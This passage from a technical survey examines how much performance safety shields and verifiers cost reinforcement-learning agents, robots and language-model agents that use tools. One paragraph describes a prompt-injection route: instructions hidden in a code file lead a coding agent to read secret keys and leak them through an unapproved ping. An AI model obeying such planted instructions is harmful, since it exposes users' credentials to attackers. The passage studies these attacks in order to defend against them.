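The first term is the loss an unrestricted learner would incur anyway. With 4 alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a million rounds, it is 2,000, and the second term, which the safety rule adds, is only 80. If the firm instead builds up its whole reserve before the first experiment, the guarantee is worse by a factor of about 20. A stricter rule, with α = 0.001, raises the second term to 8,000. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

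This rule reduces performance only slightly, partly because gains can offset losses, whereas they cannot offset a fall from a ledge. It also never excludes the best action, since that action earns at least as much as the default. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the baseline requirement to every round separately, so gains in one round can no longer offset losses in another. The best action is still allowed, and it still earns more than the required minimum.

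### Zero violation over whole episodes

Liu and colleagues study constrained Markov decision processes with a budget τ on the expected cost per episode. They assume that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below τ. The agent repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ, at which point the agent knows enough to consider alternatives. In each later episode, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. The reward estimates include a bonus for unfamiliar actions, which grows as the margin τ − c₀ shrinks because a tight budget would otherwise discourage exploration.

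With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the budget. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the leading term of the regret is

H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c₀),

ignoring logarithms. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce this to

H²·⁵ S√(AK) / (τ − c₀)

by estimating more tightly how far errors in the learned model can distort a policy's cost. The difference matters in practice. Take 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, with rewards of at most 1 per step. Ignoring constants, the 2021 bound exceeds the largest possible total reward until about 320 million episodes have passed, so until then it guarantees nothing. The 2024 bound becomes informative after about 1.6 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and real agents may learn far faster.

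Both bounds double when the margin halves. Costs are never negative, so the margin can't exceed the budget, and the bounds go to infinity as the budget approaches zero. The theorems therefore don't cover a rule that forbids failure outright. "Zero violation" here refers only to the *expected* cost, so individual episodes can still end in a fall.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a safe policy exists but doesn't know what it is. Its total violation stays below a fixed bound however long it learns. This is consistent with the √(ST) lower bound because the two papers count violations differently. Liu and colleagues let episodes under budget cancel episodes over budget, which can hide violations. Wei and colleagues give the example of a cost that alternates between −1 and +1, where anything above zero breaks the rule. After 100 episodes the total is zero, even though the agent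 has broken the rule 50 times.

### Can safe exploration be almost free?

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must produce a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. They prove that a safety constraint during exploration raises the required number of episodes by at most a constant factor over the best earlier results for unconstrained exploration.

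The agent again starts with a safe policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin. It repeatedly picks the policy it is most uncertain about from those it can already certify as safe, and adds a few random actions. It keeps enough of the budget in reserve to cover the risk of those actions.

The budget makes this possible by letting the agent try a dangerous action occasionally. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to fall on up to 1% of trips, and its known policy falls on 0.5%. A new route with a 2% risk would break the rule if the robot always took it, but the robot can take it on a third of its trips, since ⅔ × 0.5% + ⅓ × 2% = 1%. It then needs three times as many trips to learn as much about the route. This factor is constant, but it would be larger if the known policy's risk were closer to the limit. If the rule allowed no falls, the robot could never try the route.

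The result also counts only episodes and leaves out the reward the agent could have earned during exploration, all of which the regret bounds above include. Xiong and colleagues likewise find that safety adds little to the number of episodes in reward-free learning when the required accuracy is high, but their agent has no safe start and breaks the rule while exploring.

| Setting | Known at the start | What the rule limits | Proved cost, ignoring constants and logarithms |
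|---|---|---|---|
| No safe start (Xiong and colleagues) | No safe action | Cost at every step | Violation of at least √(ST), if regret is low |
| Safe linear bandit (Amani and colleagues) | A seed of safe actions | Every action | Regret √T with a known gap, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Conservative bandit (Wu and colleagues) | A default action | Total reward so far | Extra regret n/(αμ₀) |
| Constrained process (Yu and colleagues) | A safe policy and its cost | Expected cost per episode | Regret √K, divided by the margin |
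| Reward-free learning (Huang and colleagues) | A safe policy and its margin | Expected cost per episode | A constant factor more episodes |

### Better regions that the agent never finds

In every setting in the table that has a safe start, the agent can eventually learn enough to approach the best policy that obeys the rule, but this is not true in general. SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) searches for the best input to an unknown function without testing unsafe inputs. SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the idea to an agent that must move between states and be able to return. Both methods assume that safety changes smoothly, so a measurement at one point gives information about nearby points. They start from a seed and expand the region certified as safe, but they can become unable to expand it further.

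Suppose a robot moves along a line and can stop to measure the ground only at whole metres. The ground holds its weight wherever a firmness score is at least zero, and the robot knows that the score changes by at most 1 per metre. It starts at 0. Measurements are exact, and the true scores are:

| Position (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

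A score of 2 at the start certifies positions 1 and 2 as safe. A score of 2 at position 1 then certifies position 3. The robot measures 0.8 at position 3, so the score at position 4 could be as low as −0.2, and the robot goes no further. The whole line is in fact safe. If a delivery at position 3 earns 5 and one at position 7 earns 9, the robot loses 4 on every trip. Yet its regret is zero relative to the best position it can certify, which is the comparison that guarantees for this kind of algorithm usually use.

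This is a conservatism cost. More trips won't reduce it, but better prior knowledge would. If the engineers could show that firmness changes by at most 0.7 per metre, the firmness of 0.8 at position 3 would be enough to certify position 4 as safe, and the robot could continue to 7. Stopping to measure every half metre might also get it across.

If the ground at position 4 really were too soft, no safe policy could reach position 7, whatever it measured, so the lost 4 points would be specification cost. The loss is classified differently for a program that tunes a dial, because the program can jump from setting 3 to setting 7 without passing through 4. Setting 7 is safe but the program can't prove it, and an engineer could recover the loss by certifying 7 as a second starting point.

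### Shields that learn their own model

Probabilistic shields can get stuck in the same way. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, its shield guards against the worst case, like the robust shields described earlier. But it uses data from the agent's experience and updates every 1,000 episodes. Early on, such a shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one with little data. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that could show the second is safe.

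When the agent could explore only permitted actions, it failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments. The paper fixes this by letting random exploration, on 5% of steps, ignore the shield, but training is then no longer strictly safe.

Not knowing the model greatly reduced the reward in a task called Gravity, where the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Averaged over 100 runs, an unshielded agent earned 30.4, but 99% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield with the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.9 and unsafe episodes to 4.5%. With a learned shield, about the same share of episodes were unsafe, 4%, but the agent earned only 8.3. So shielding with the true model lowered the reward by about 10 points, and having to learn the model lowered it by another 12. Some of that 12-point drop may be because the agent has more trouble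 learning when the shield keeps changing during training.

Designers can recover reward by having the learned shield look fewer steps ahead, at the price of more crashes:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward in Gravity | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 22% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

The agent with the learned shield had to accept roughly three times as many unsafe episodes as the agent whose shield knew the model to earn about as much. The trade-off can also be abrupt. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it risks slipping at each step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road, earned 9.6 and failed in 40% of episodes. With 100 steps, it took the safe road, earned 5.1 and never failed.

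Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In Gravity, updates every 250 episodes eliminated unsafe episodes but reduced the reward to −2.3, while updates every 2,000 episodes gave a reward of 12.9 with 8% of episodes unsafe. In a task where an ant must get around a predator, frequent updates made both reward and safety worse. One possible reason is that an early estimate, based on few visits, commits the agent to a poor route and leaves it with little data about the alternatives.

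In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach to expansion. Their shield starts from a seed set in which the agent can stay with high probability. The method uses one batch of data to find a larger candidate set and a fresh, independent batch to test it. The shield expands only if the larger set passes the test and contains the old one. The second batch is necessary because a search for the largest set that looks safe tends to select places that random errors in the data make look safer than they are.

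Safe exploration requires extra data because the agent may not use the test data for learning. The confidence level applies to each test separately, so the overall risk of a mistake grows each time the agent expands the safe set. Keeping this risk low requires stricter tests, which need more data or certify smaller sets.

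## How does the cost grow with the complexity of the environment?

As an environment becomes more complex, building a shield takes more computation. The shield may also block more safe actions, which raises the conservatism cost. The first problem often causes the second, because engineers who cannot compute an accurate shield have to use a cruder one, which must reject every action it cannot distinguish from a dangerous one. More data can enlarge a certified set, but only if the verifier can complete the calculation. The theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that a perfect shield would have no conservatism cost in an environment of any size.

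### Too many states for a grid

The most direct way to find the safe set is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a form of the reachability analysis introduced earlier. It gives each state s the value

V(s) = max over control strategies of { min over time of ℓ(sₜ) },

where ℓ measures how far a state is from failure and is zero or negative inside the failure set. V(s) is therefore the closest the system comes to failure when it does its best to stay away, and s is safe if V(s) is positive. Standard software calculates V at every point of a grid laid over the state variables.

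With 100 points per axis, a grid covering a car's two position coordinates, heading and speed has 100⁴ = 10⁸ points, which take up 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Adding a pedestrian's two position coordinates raises the total to 10¹² points and 4 terabytes. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) says this exponential growth limits the method to systems with few variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six. Even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers usually do the calculation in advance.

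Faster hardware helps only a little as variables are added. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that recalculates the full grid in real time on the robot. But each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100, so even a thousandfold speed-up allows only one and a half more variables.

The obvious saving is a coarser grid, and this is where computation turns into lost performance. Suppose a computer can hold 10⁸ cells, and the true safe set fills the whole gridded region. Suppose also that rounding makes the verifier reject the outermost layer of cells on every side. The share of the safe set that it certifies then depends on how many variables have to share the 10⁸ cells:

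| State variables | Cells per axis | Share of the safe set certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 99.96% |
| 4 | 100 | 92% |
| 6 | 21 | 55% |
| 8 | 10 | 17% |
| 10 | 6 | 2% |

Every row uses the same computing budget. The missing states reduce the return when the best safe behaviour passes through them, which it often does because fast or short routes tend to run close to the limits.

Real grids can do worse than this because rejections spread from cell to cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the middle. Every starting position outside the obstacle is safe. On a grid of 16 square cells, the algorithm first marks as unsafe the cells that overlap the obstacle. The point moves into a marked cell from some positions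 in the neighbouring cells, so the algorithm marks those neighbours too. It continues until it has rejected all 16 cells.

A finer grid could help, but changing the coordinates takes less computation in this example. The point always stays the same distance from the centre, so if the grid uses distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical position, no safe cell leads to an unsafe one. In three case studies, such changes of coordinates shrank the grid, often by several orders of magnitude, and the final controllers performed slightly better. But someone has to find the right coordinates, which took knowledge of the system in two of the three cases.

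Engineers can also divide some variables more finely than others. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that accepts a different cell size for each variable. Six variables need only 10⁸ cells if two have 100 divisions each and the other four have 10 each.

### Simple shapes instead of grids

Set-based methods avoid the grid by tracking a single shape that contains every state the system could reach. One common shape is the zonotope, the set of all points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding each vector in a list, scaled by any number between −1 and 1. If the system is linear, multiplying the centre and each vector by a matrix moves the whole shape forward one step. With n variables and 10n vectors, this takes about 10n³ multiplications, or 10 million for 100 variables. A grid over the same 100 variables, with 100 points per axis, would need 10²⁰⁰ points.

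The shape must contain every reachable state, and it usually also contains some unreachable ones. This is called over-approximation, and Krasowski and colleagues describe it as the main way verifiers check an action. The action passes only if the whole shape stays clear of failure. If an obstacle touches even an unreachable corner of the shape, the verifier rejects the action, and the certified set shrinks.

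The waste can grow quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the reachable states form a ball and the verifier encloses it in a box. The box is 1.3 times as large as the ball in two dimensions, 12 times as large in six, and 400 times as large in ten. Zonotopes fit better than boxes because their sides can slant, but a closer fit needs more vectors and more computation. Set-based methods thus need a moderate amount of computation instead of an exponential amount, but their looser fit causes the verifier to reject more actions.

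### Crowds and worst-case assumptions

Each moving obstacle adds variables to the state, so a joint grid for a robot and ten pedestrians is too large to compute. Engineers usually treat each obstacle separately instead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that in coordinates relative to an obstacle, a collision is always the same region around the origin. Engineers can therefore compute one small shield and use a copy for every obstacle. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles, but the robot may take only actions that every copy permits.

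Suppose each obstacle independently rules out 10% of the robot's actions. With ten obstacles, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the actions remain, and with fifty, 0.5% remain. A robot that chooses from 20 actions would have about seven left among ten obstacles, but among fifty it would have none about 90% of the time.

Some of these actions would risk a collision, and losing them is part of the specification cost. But suppose only half of the actions each obstacle rules out are dangerous, and the verifier rejects the other half because its assumptions about how people move are too pessimistic. With ten obstacles, the verifier certifies 35% of all actions, although 60% are safe. With fifty, it certifies 0.5%, although 7.7% are safe. The share of safe actions that it certifies therefore falls from more than half to one in fifteen.

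Obstacles are rarely independent. Ten people standing on the left mostly rule out the same left turns, so they leave the robot more freedom than the formula implies. But separate shields can conflict. One may require the robot to dodge left and another require it to dodge right, so that no action satisfies both. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) therefore combines shields only if every state has at least one action that they all permit.

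A provably safe planner is pessimistic because it must allow for the worst that other agents might do. A person who can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of 13 square metres after one second and 314 square metres after five. A robot that plans five seconds ahead and has to avoid all such circles soon has nowhere to go in a busy corridor.

Trautman and Krause named the freezing robot problem in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. They argued that the robot needs a model of how people cooperate, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. More accurate predictions of each person's movement would not solve the problem. This remedy is awkward for a shield because a safety proof that assumes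 people step aside doesn't apply when someone fails to do so.

Worst-case assumptions need not reduce performance much when there are few other agents. Pranger and Könighofer shielded an agent against a worst-case adversary, and it still reached its goal in a grid with one adversary and paths around it.

### When the agent cannot see everything

When sensors leave the true state uncertain, a shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations so far, a set called the belief support. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and harmless unless there is a gas leak. A hard rule forbids turning it on as long as a leak remains possible.

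The agent can sometimes regain blocked moves by gathering information. In Evade, one of the partly visible grid tasks described earlier, the agent can use a turn to scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one episode, the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been nearby, and the agent responded with a scan, losing a turn because of poor sensing.

The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of states. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports (sets of states the agent might be in), so 37 states already allow about 137 billion. Deciding whether a policy can avoid failure and still be certain of reaching its goal is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Software remains usable in practice because most of the possible belief supports never arise.

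Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, measured how long it takes to build such shields. They also tried splitting each environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a maze, and building a sub-shield for each. They stopped any calculation that ran longer than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Task | States | One shield for everything | Sub-shields |
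|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle | 401 | Stopped | 1,605 s |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade | 16,391 | Stopped | 1,609 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept | 49,235 | Stopped | 4,601 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The software failed on Obstacle, which has 401 states, but finished Evade, which has 10,368, in 25 minutes. This is probably because the agent in Evade can see the squares around it, while the agent in Obstacle learns only whether it is standing on a trap, on the exit or on neither. Most squares in Obstacle therefore look alike, and the lists of possible positions are long.

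Sub-shields let the method handle larger environments, though the increase was smaller than the hundredfold one the paper claims. Where the paper gives state counts for both approaches, the largest environment that sub-shields handled had 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest that a single shield handled.

Using sub-shields instead of a single shield took less computation but lowered performance during training. Agents with sub-shields succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After training, both shielded groups succeeded in 95% of runs, and unshielded agents in 40%. The boundaries between parts may be one cause of the slower start. A sub-shield for a quadrant where no episode begins has to allow for every square from which the agent might have entered, and it permits fewer actions when more positions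 are possible. In environments too large for a single shield, agents with sub-shields still did much better than unshielded ones.

A shield that is too cautious to keep permanently can still be useful in training. In the 2022 study, Carr and colleagues removed the shield from some agents after 1,000 episodes. After training, agents that had lost it abruptly broke the rule in an average of 502 episodes, compared with 5 for agents whose shield faded out gradually and 1,023 for agents that never had one. Gradually removing the shield recovers whatever reward it was blocking, but the agent's actions are no longer provably safe.

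### Robots that must share the space

When several agents cooperate, the joint state includes the variables of all of them. Brorholt and colleagues consider a line of ten cars, where the front car is part of the environment and an agent controls each of the other nine. The state consists of ten speeds and nine gaps, so with ten values for each, a joint grid would have 10¹⁹ cells. Instead, they give each agent its own shield, which uses only the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. With ten values for each variable, the nine shields' grids would have 9,000 cells in total.

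Giving each car a separate shield is not enough, because no car can stop the one behind from running into it. Separate shields work if each is designed on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. In the case studies, this approach cut computation time from hours to seconds. The cars also do not need to communicate on the road.

Fixing responsibilities in advance removes some safe options. Suppose n robots surround an empty square and each can enter it or wait. The group is safe if at most one robot enters, so n + 1 combinations of moves are safe. If the robots cannot communicate, each needs its own list of permitted moves that is safe whatever the others choose from theirs. The most permissive lists let one designated robot enter or wait and make the others wait, so only two combinations remain. That is two of the three safe combinations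 with two robots, and two of the five with four. If the designers have not chosen that robot in advance, every robot must wait, which leaves only one combination.

The permissive shield that Yang and Yoshida tested applies this principle by searching for the largest set of safe combinations that it can split into separate lists. They also varied the number of robots and how far each could see. The table shows how often all the robots reached their targets on a 4 × 4 grid when they moved at random among the permitted actions.

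| Robots | Squares each can see | No shield | Conservative shield | Permissive shield | Permissive shield ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 5% | 93% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 6% | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 1% | 53% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 1% | 26% | 41% |

Adding a third robot lowered success under the permissive shield from 93% to 53%, even with the wider view. Narrowing the view from two squares to one reduced success by two percentage points with two robots but by 28 with three, so crowding and a narrow view make each other's effects worse. A robot with a narrow view can manage when it has to allow for only one other robot, but with two others the shield often cannot find any move that is safe in every case. The conservative shield failed nearly everywhere, and a wider view did not help.

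### Looking further ahead

Long tasks create a different problem for a shield, because over-approximation compounds. A verifier that predicts many steps ahead starts each step from the over-approximated result of the last. If the over-approximation at each step adds 5% to the width of the predicted shape, the shape is more than 11 times its correct width after 50 steps.

A shield that learns its model also needs more data. The proof by Hashimoto and colleagues works backwards through the horizon and requires an independent dataset for each step, so a guarantee over 100 steps needs 100 datasets. If the state is continuous, the method also covers the state space with a lattice and allows for the error between lattice points, which shrinks the certified set further.

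Under a probabilistic rule, the shield may have to keep a record of the whole episode, because the risk allowed for an action depends on the risks already taken. Heck and colleagues found that the time needed to update such a shield during use grew in proportion to the episode's length. Even so, their shields answered at least 700 queries per second, including on a model with 87,000 states.

They also tested a version that needs less computation and uses only the current state. The comparison below uses agents trained without regard to safety, under a rule that allowed a 20% chance of failure.

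| Task | States | Choices permitted with memory | Choices permitted without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 15 | 97% | 74% |
| Power management | 797 | 91% | 92% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 66% | 24% |
| Larger drone delivery | 87,000 | 74% | 16% |

In power management, dropping the memory caused no loss and reduced memory use from about 390 megabytes to 27. In the two drone tasks, it removed most of the freedom the full shield allowed.

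Designers can also limit how far ahead the shield looks. Brorholt and colleagues criticize earlier multi-agent designs for this, because checking only the next k steps cannot rule out a failure that becomes unavoidable at step k but happens later. In the gravity-well experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter lookahead brought more reward but also more crashes.

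### Learned shields

The main counterargument is that a neural network can learn the value function V without a grid. Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a network by working backwards from failure one time step at a time, and report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 state variables. For 80 variables, a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁶⁰ cells. Their filter also ran in real time on a physical model car and kept it from colliding on tracks not used in training. Oh and colleagues list other learned filters for walking robots, robot arms, air traffic control and high-speed racing.

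Such a network removes most of the computation, but its output is an estimate. If engineers knew the estimate was never wrong by more than e, they could keep the guarantee by accepting only states with an estimated value above e. The shield would then exclude only a strip of safe states along the edge of the safe set. But finding a reliable e means checking the network across the entire state space, which in 80 dimensions runs into the original problem. Testing it on random samples gives statistical confidence but not proof.

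The rollout check described earlier can restore the proof, with the network as the fallback controller. The work grows with the length of the simulation and the computation each step takes, so it does not grow exponentially with the number of variables. With this check, the simulated car that Oh and colleagues tested never broke the rule. An inaccurate network also does less harm in this design. If the learned fallback is poor, the simulation fails more often and the shield rejects more actions, so the agent loses more performance to caution but the guarantee still holds.

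The proof still depends on the simulator, and each rollout covers only one possible future. If ten different disturbances could occur at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ futures to check, so the verifier has to enclose them in a larger set that may also include futures that can't happen. Learned shields therefore scale fairly well for machines whose behaviour is predictable, but they help much less in a crowd, where it is uncertain what other people will do.

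### Why there is no single growth rate

No general law gives the reward lost as a function of an environment's size, and there is good reason not to expect one, because the loss depends on how tightly the safety rule constrains the most rewarding behaviour, which a count of states or variables does not measure. Painting each of the delivery robot's parcels one of ten colours multiplies the number of states by ten without affecting safety or the best route, but one extra pedestrian in a narrow corridor may block the only way through.

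In the models that Heck and colleagues used, a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk was by far the most restrictive in the smallest model. It permitted 2% of a reckless agent's choices in the 15-state corridor, compared with 77% in the power-management model with 797 states and 16% in the drone model with 87,000.

Results from different papers also cannot be combined into one curve. Carr and colleagues measure computing time and success, Heck and colleagues count permitted choices, and Yang and Yoshida count arrivals by robots that move at random. "Complexity" means the number of variables in one study and the number of robots or how far they can see in another. The verification methods also differ, so a larger loss in a larger environment might come from a weaker verifier.

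The unshielded baseline also changes with complexity. In Yang and Yoshida's experiment, when each robot could see two squares, the permissive shield's lead in success rate over no shield fell from 66 percentage points with two robots to 50 with three. But the ratio of the shielded success rate to the unshielded rate rose from 3.4 to 17, mainly because unshielded random robots hardly ever succeed when there are three of them.

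A better test would vary one source of complexity at a time and, at each level, train agents to convergence with no shield, with a shield that is practical to compute, and with the most permissive shield that can be computed. The performance gap between the two shielded agents would show how conservatism grows with complexity. This test would work only in environments small enough to compute the more permissive shield, so predictions for larger ones would still be extrapolations.

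## What does the restriction cost language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, either messages to the user or tool calls, which are requests to other software such as "cancel ticket 4417". An airline's customer-service agent may have only 16 tools, but it can fill in their details in countless ways, and no known equation predicts what a customer will say next. Shields for these agents therefore mostly check the tool calls and not the conversation.

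In published tests, the restriction's effect ranges from improving performance to making the agent fail almost every task it could otherwise complete. The performance loss is smallest when engineers write a few precise rules for one job, and largest when the rules are broad or were written for a different job. Stronger models generally lose less.

### Checking a tool call

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle for checking an agent's calls in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. When the agent issues a call t in state s, the checker pauses the call and predicts the next state, s′ = Δ(s, t). The call runs if the rule allows s′. Otherwise, the checker discards the prediction and sends the agent a message about the refusal. Security engineers call such a checker a reference monitor. Unlike most shields for robots, it doesn't choose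 a substitute action, so the model has to generate one.

A rule for an airline's agent might allow it to cancel a ticket only if the customer who logged in owns that ticket. The checker is ordinary code that compares two database entries, so a customer's arguments can't change its result. If the database is correct and every cancellation passes through the checker, the agent provably can't cancel a stranger's ticket. Engineers also don't need to compute a safe set for such rules, because the agent can always decline to cancel a ticket.

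*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives an example of how the proof can fail. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran "ping", which tests network connections, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker. The rules left out this effect of ping, much as the water tank's model could understate how fast the tank fills.

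Other rules depend on facts that no database holds, such as whether a message contains confidential figures. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which a classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. A checker that ignores anything below 0.5 would let the agent send both to an outside service. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70, depending on how the two are correlated. Their method computes an upper bound that holds for every possible correlation and compares it with the permitted risk. The bound is safe but can overstate the risk. For ten messages with a 5% risk each, it is 50%, but the chance that at least one is confidential is about 40% if the risks are independent. This overestimate adds to the performance lost to conservatism.

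### Can enforcement raise success?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested how many rules ordinary code can enforce and how that enforcement affects the agent. It used three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (airline customer service), CAR-bench (a car's voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (work with medical records). The first two have written policies. MedAgentBench has none, so the researchers had language models generate one with 88 rules.

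Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 statements that were really rules for the agent. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's details or making the user press a confirm button. The other five required the checker to track the order of events or the movement of information. The 33 unenforceable rules involved tone, invented facts, common sense and the like. One prohibited the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Engineers could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

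The researchers then ran the agents with and without enforcement. The policy was in the prompt both times.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs that broke an enforceable rule when unenforced | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
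| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

Success rose in every row, but only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5 gained a single task out of 50, and with a sample that small, the true effect could easily be a loss of several points. The MedAgentBench gain depends on the baseline. The unrestricted agent scored 0.64 when it used the benchmark's original general-purpose web requests instead of eight purpose-built tools, and the rise from 0.64 to 0.67 was not significant.

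Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. Under enforcement, an agent that makes a forbidden call learns which rule it broke and can try something else, instead of finishing with the wrong result. Enforcement also added inputs to some tools, such as the customer's identity, which might have prompted the agent to look up those details. That can't explain the gain on CAR-bench, where the tools stayed the same.

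The benchmarks also favour enforcement because the correct outcome usually obeys the rules. Some τ²-Bench customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and an agent that grants one fails the task. Blocking these refunds therefore has zero specification cost. The cost would be above zero for a company whose agent could please more customers by breaking its refund policy.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, also found little loss with a stricter kind of proof. Their agent writes short programs in Scala, a programming language, and a compiler rejects any program that could pass secret data to an unauthorised destination. The agent can still use a secret file by sending it to a trusted local model and saving the summary in another protected file. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. When the secrets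 were ordinary text, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed them in response to 8 of 11 malicious requests.

On τ²-Bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote checked programs than when they called tools directly. At most 8% of these programs needed a second attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, or five fewer repairs. But these tests mainly measure whether a model can work in an unfamiliar language, since both versions of the τ²-Bench agent had equivalent tools. They provide little evidence of how much performance an agent loses when a rule blocks the easiest way to do a job. The proof doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts, or information that leaks through the time a calculation takes.

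### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They ran each model on each task three times with each of three agent designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes. The simplest design called tools directly. The most closely supervised one added a planning step and a checker that had access to the rules and could send an action back for revision.

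A success counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule along the way. For example, changing the right booking without checking the customer's identity would be an unsafe success.

| Model and task | Overall success, plain → checked | Safe success, plain → checked | Tokens used, checked vs plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
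| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, largely determine its running cost. The checked design used two to three times as many tokens, although some of the increase came from the planning step. Overall success barely changed. Safe success was close to zero with or without the checker, so the checker did not cause the low rate.

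This is not a test of provable restriction, because the checker was the same language model with different instructions and could misjudge an action. The system also let the last proposal through after three rejections in one turn, but that happened in only 28 episodes, so misjudgement was the bigger problem. Sah and colleagues estimate that the checker caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden retail actions, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. About 94% of that model's retail episodes contained made-up identifiers, yet the table of interventions for the checked design lists only 157 in 345 episodes.

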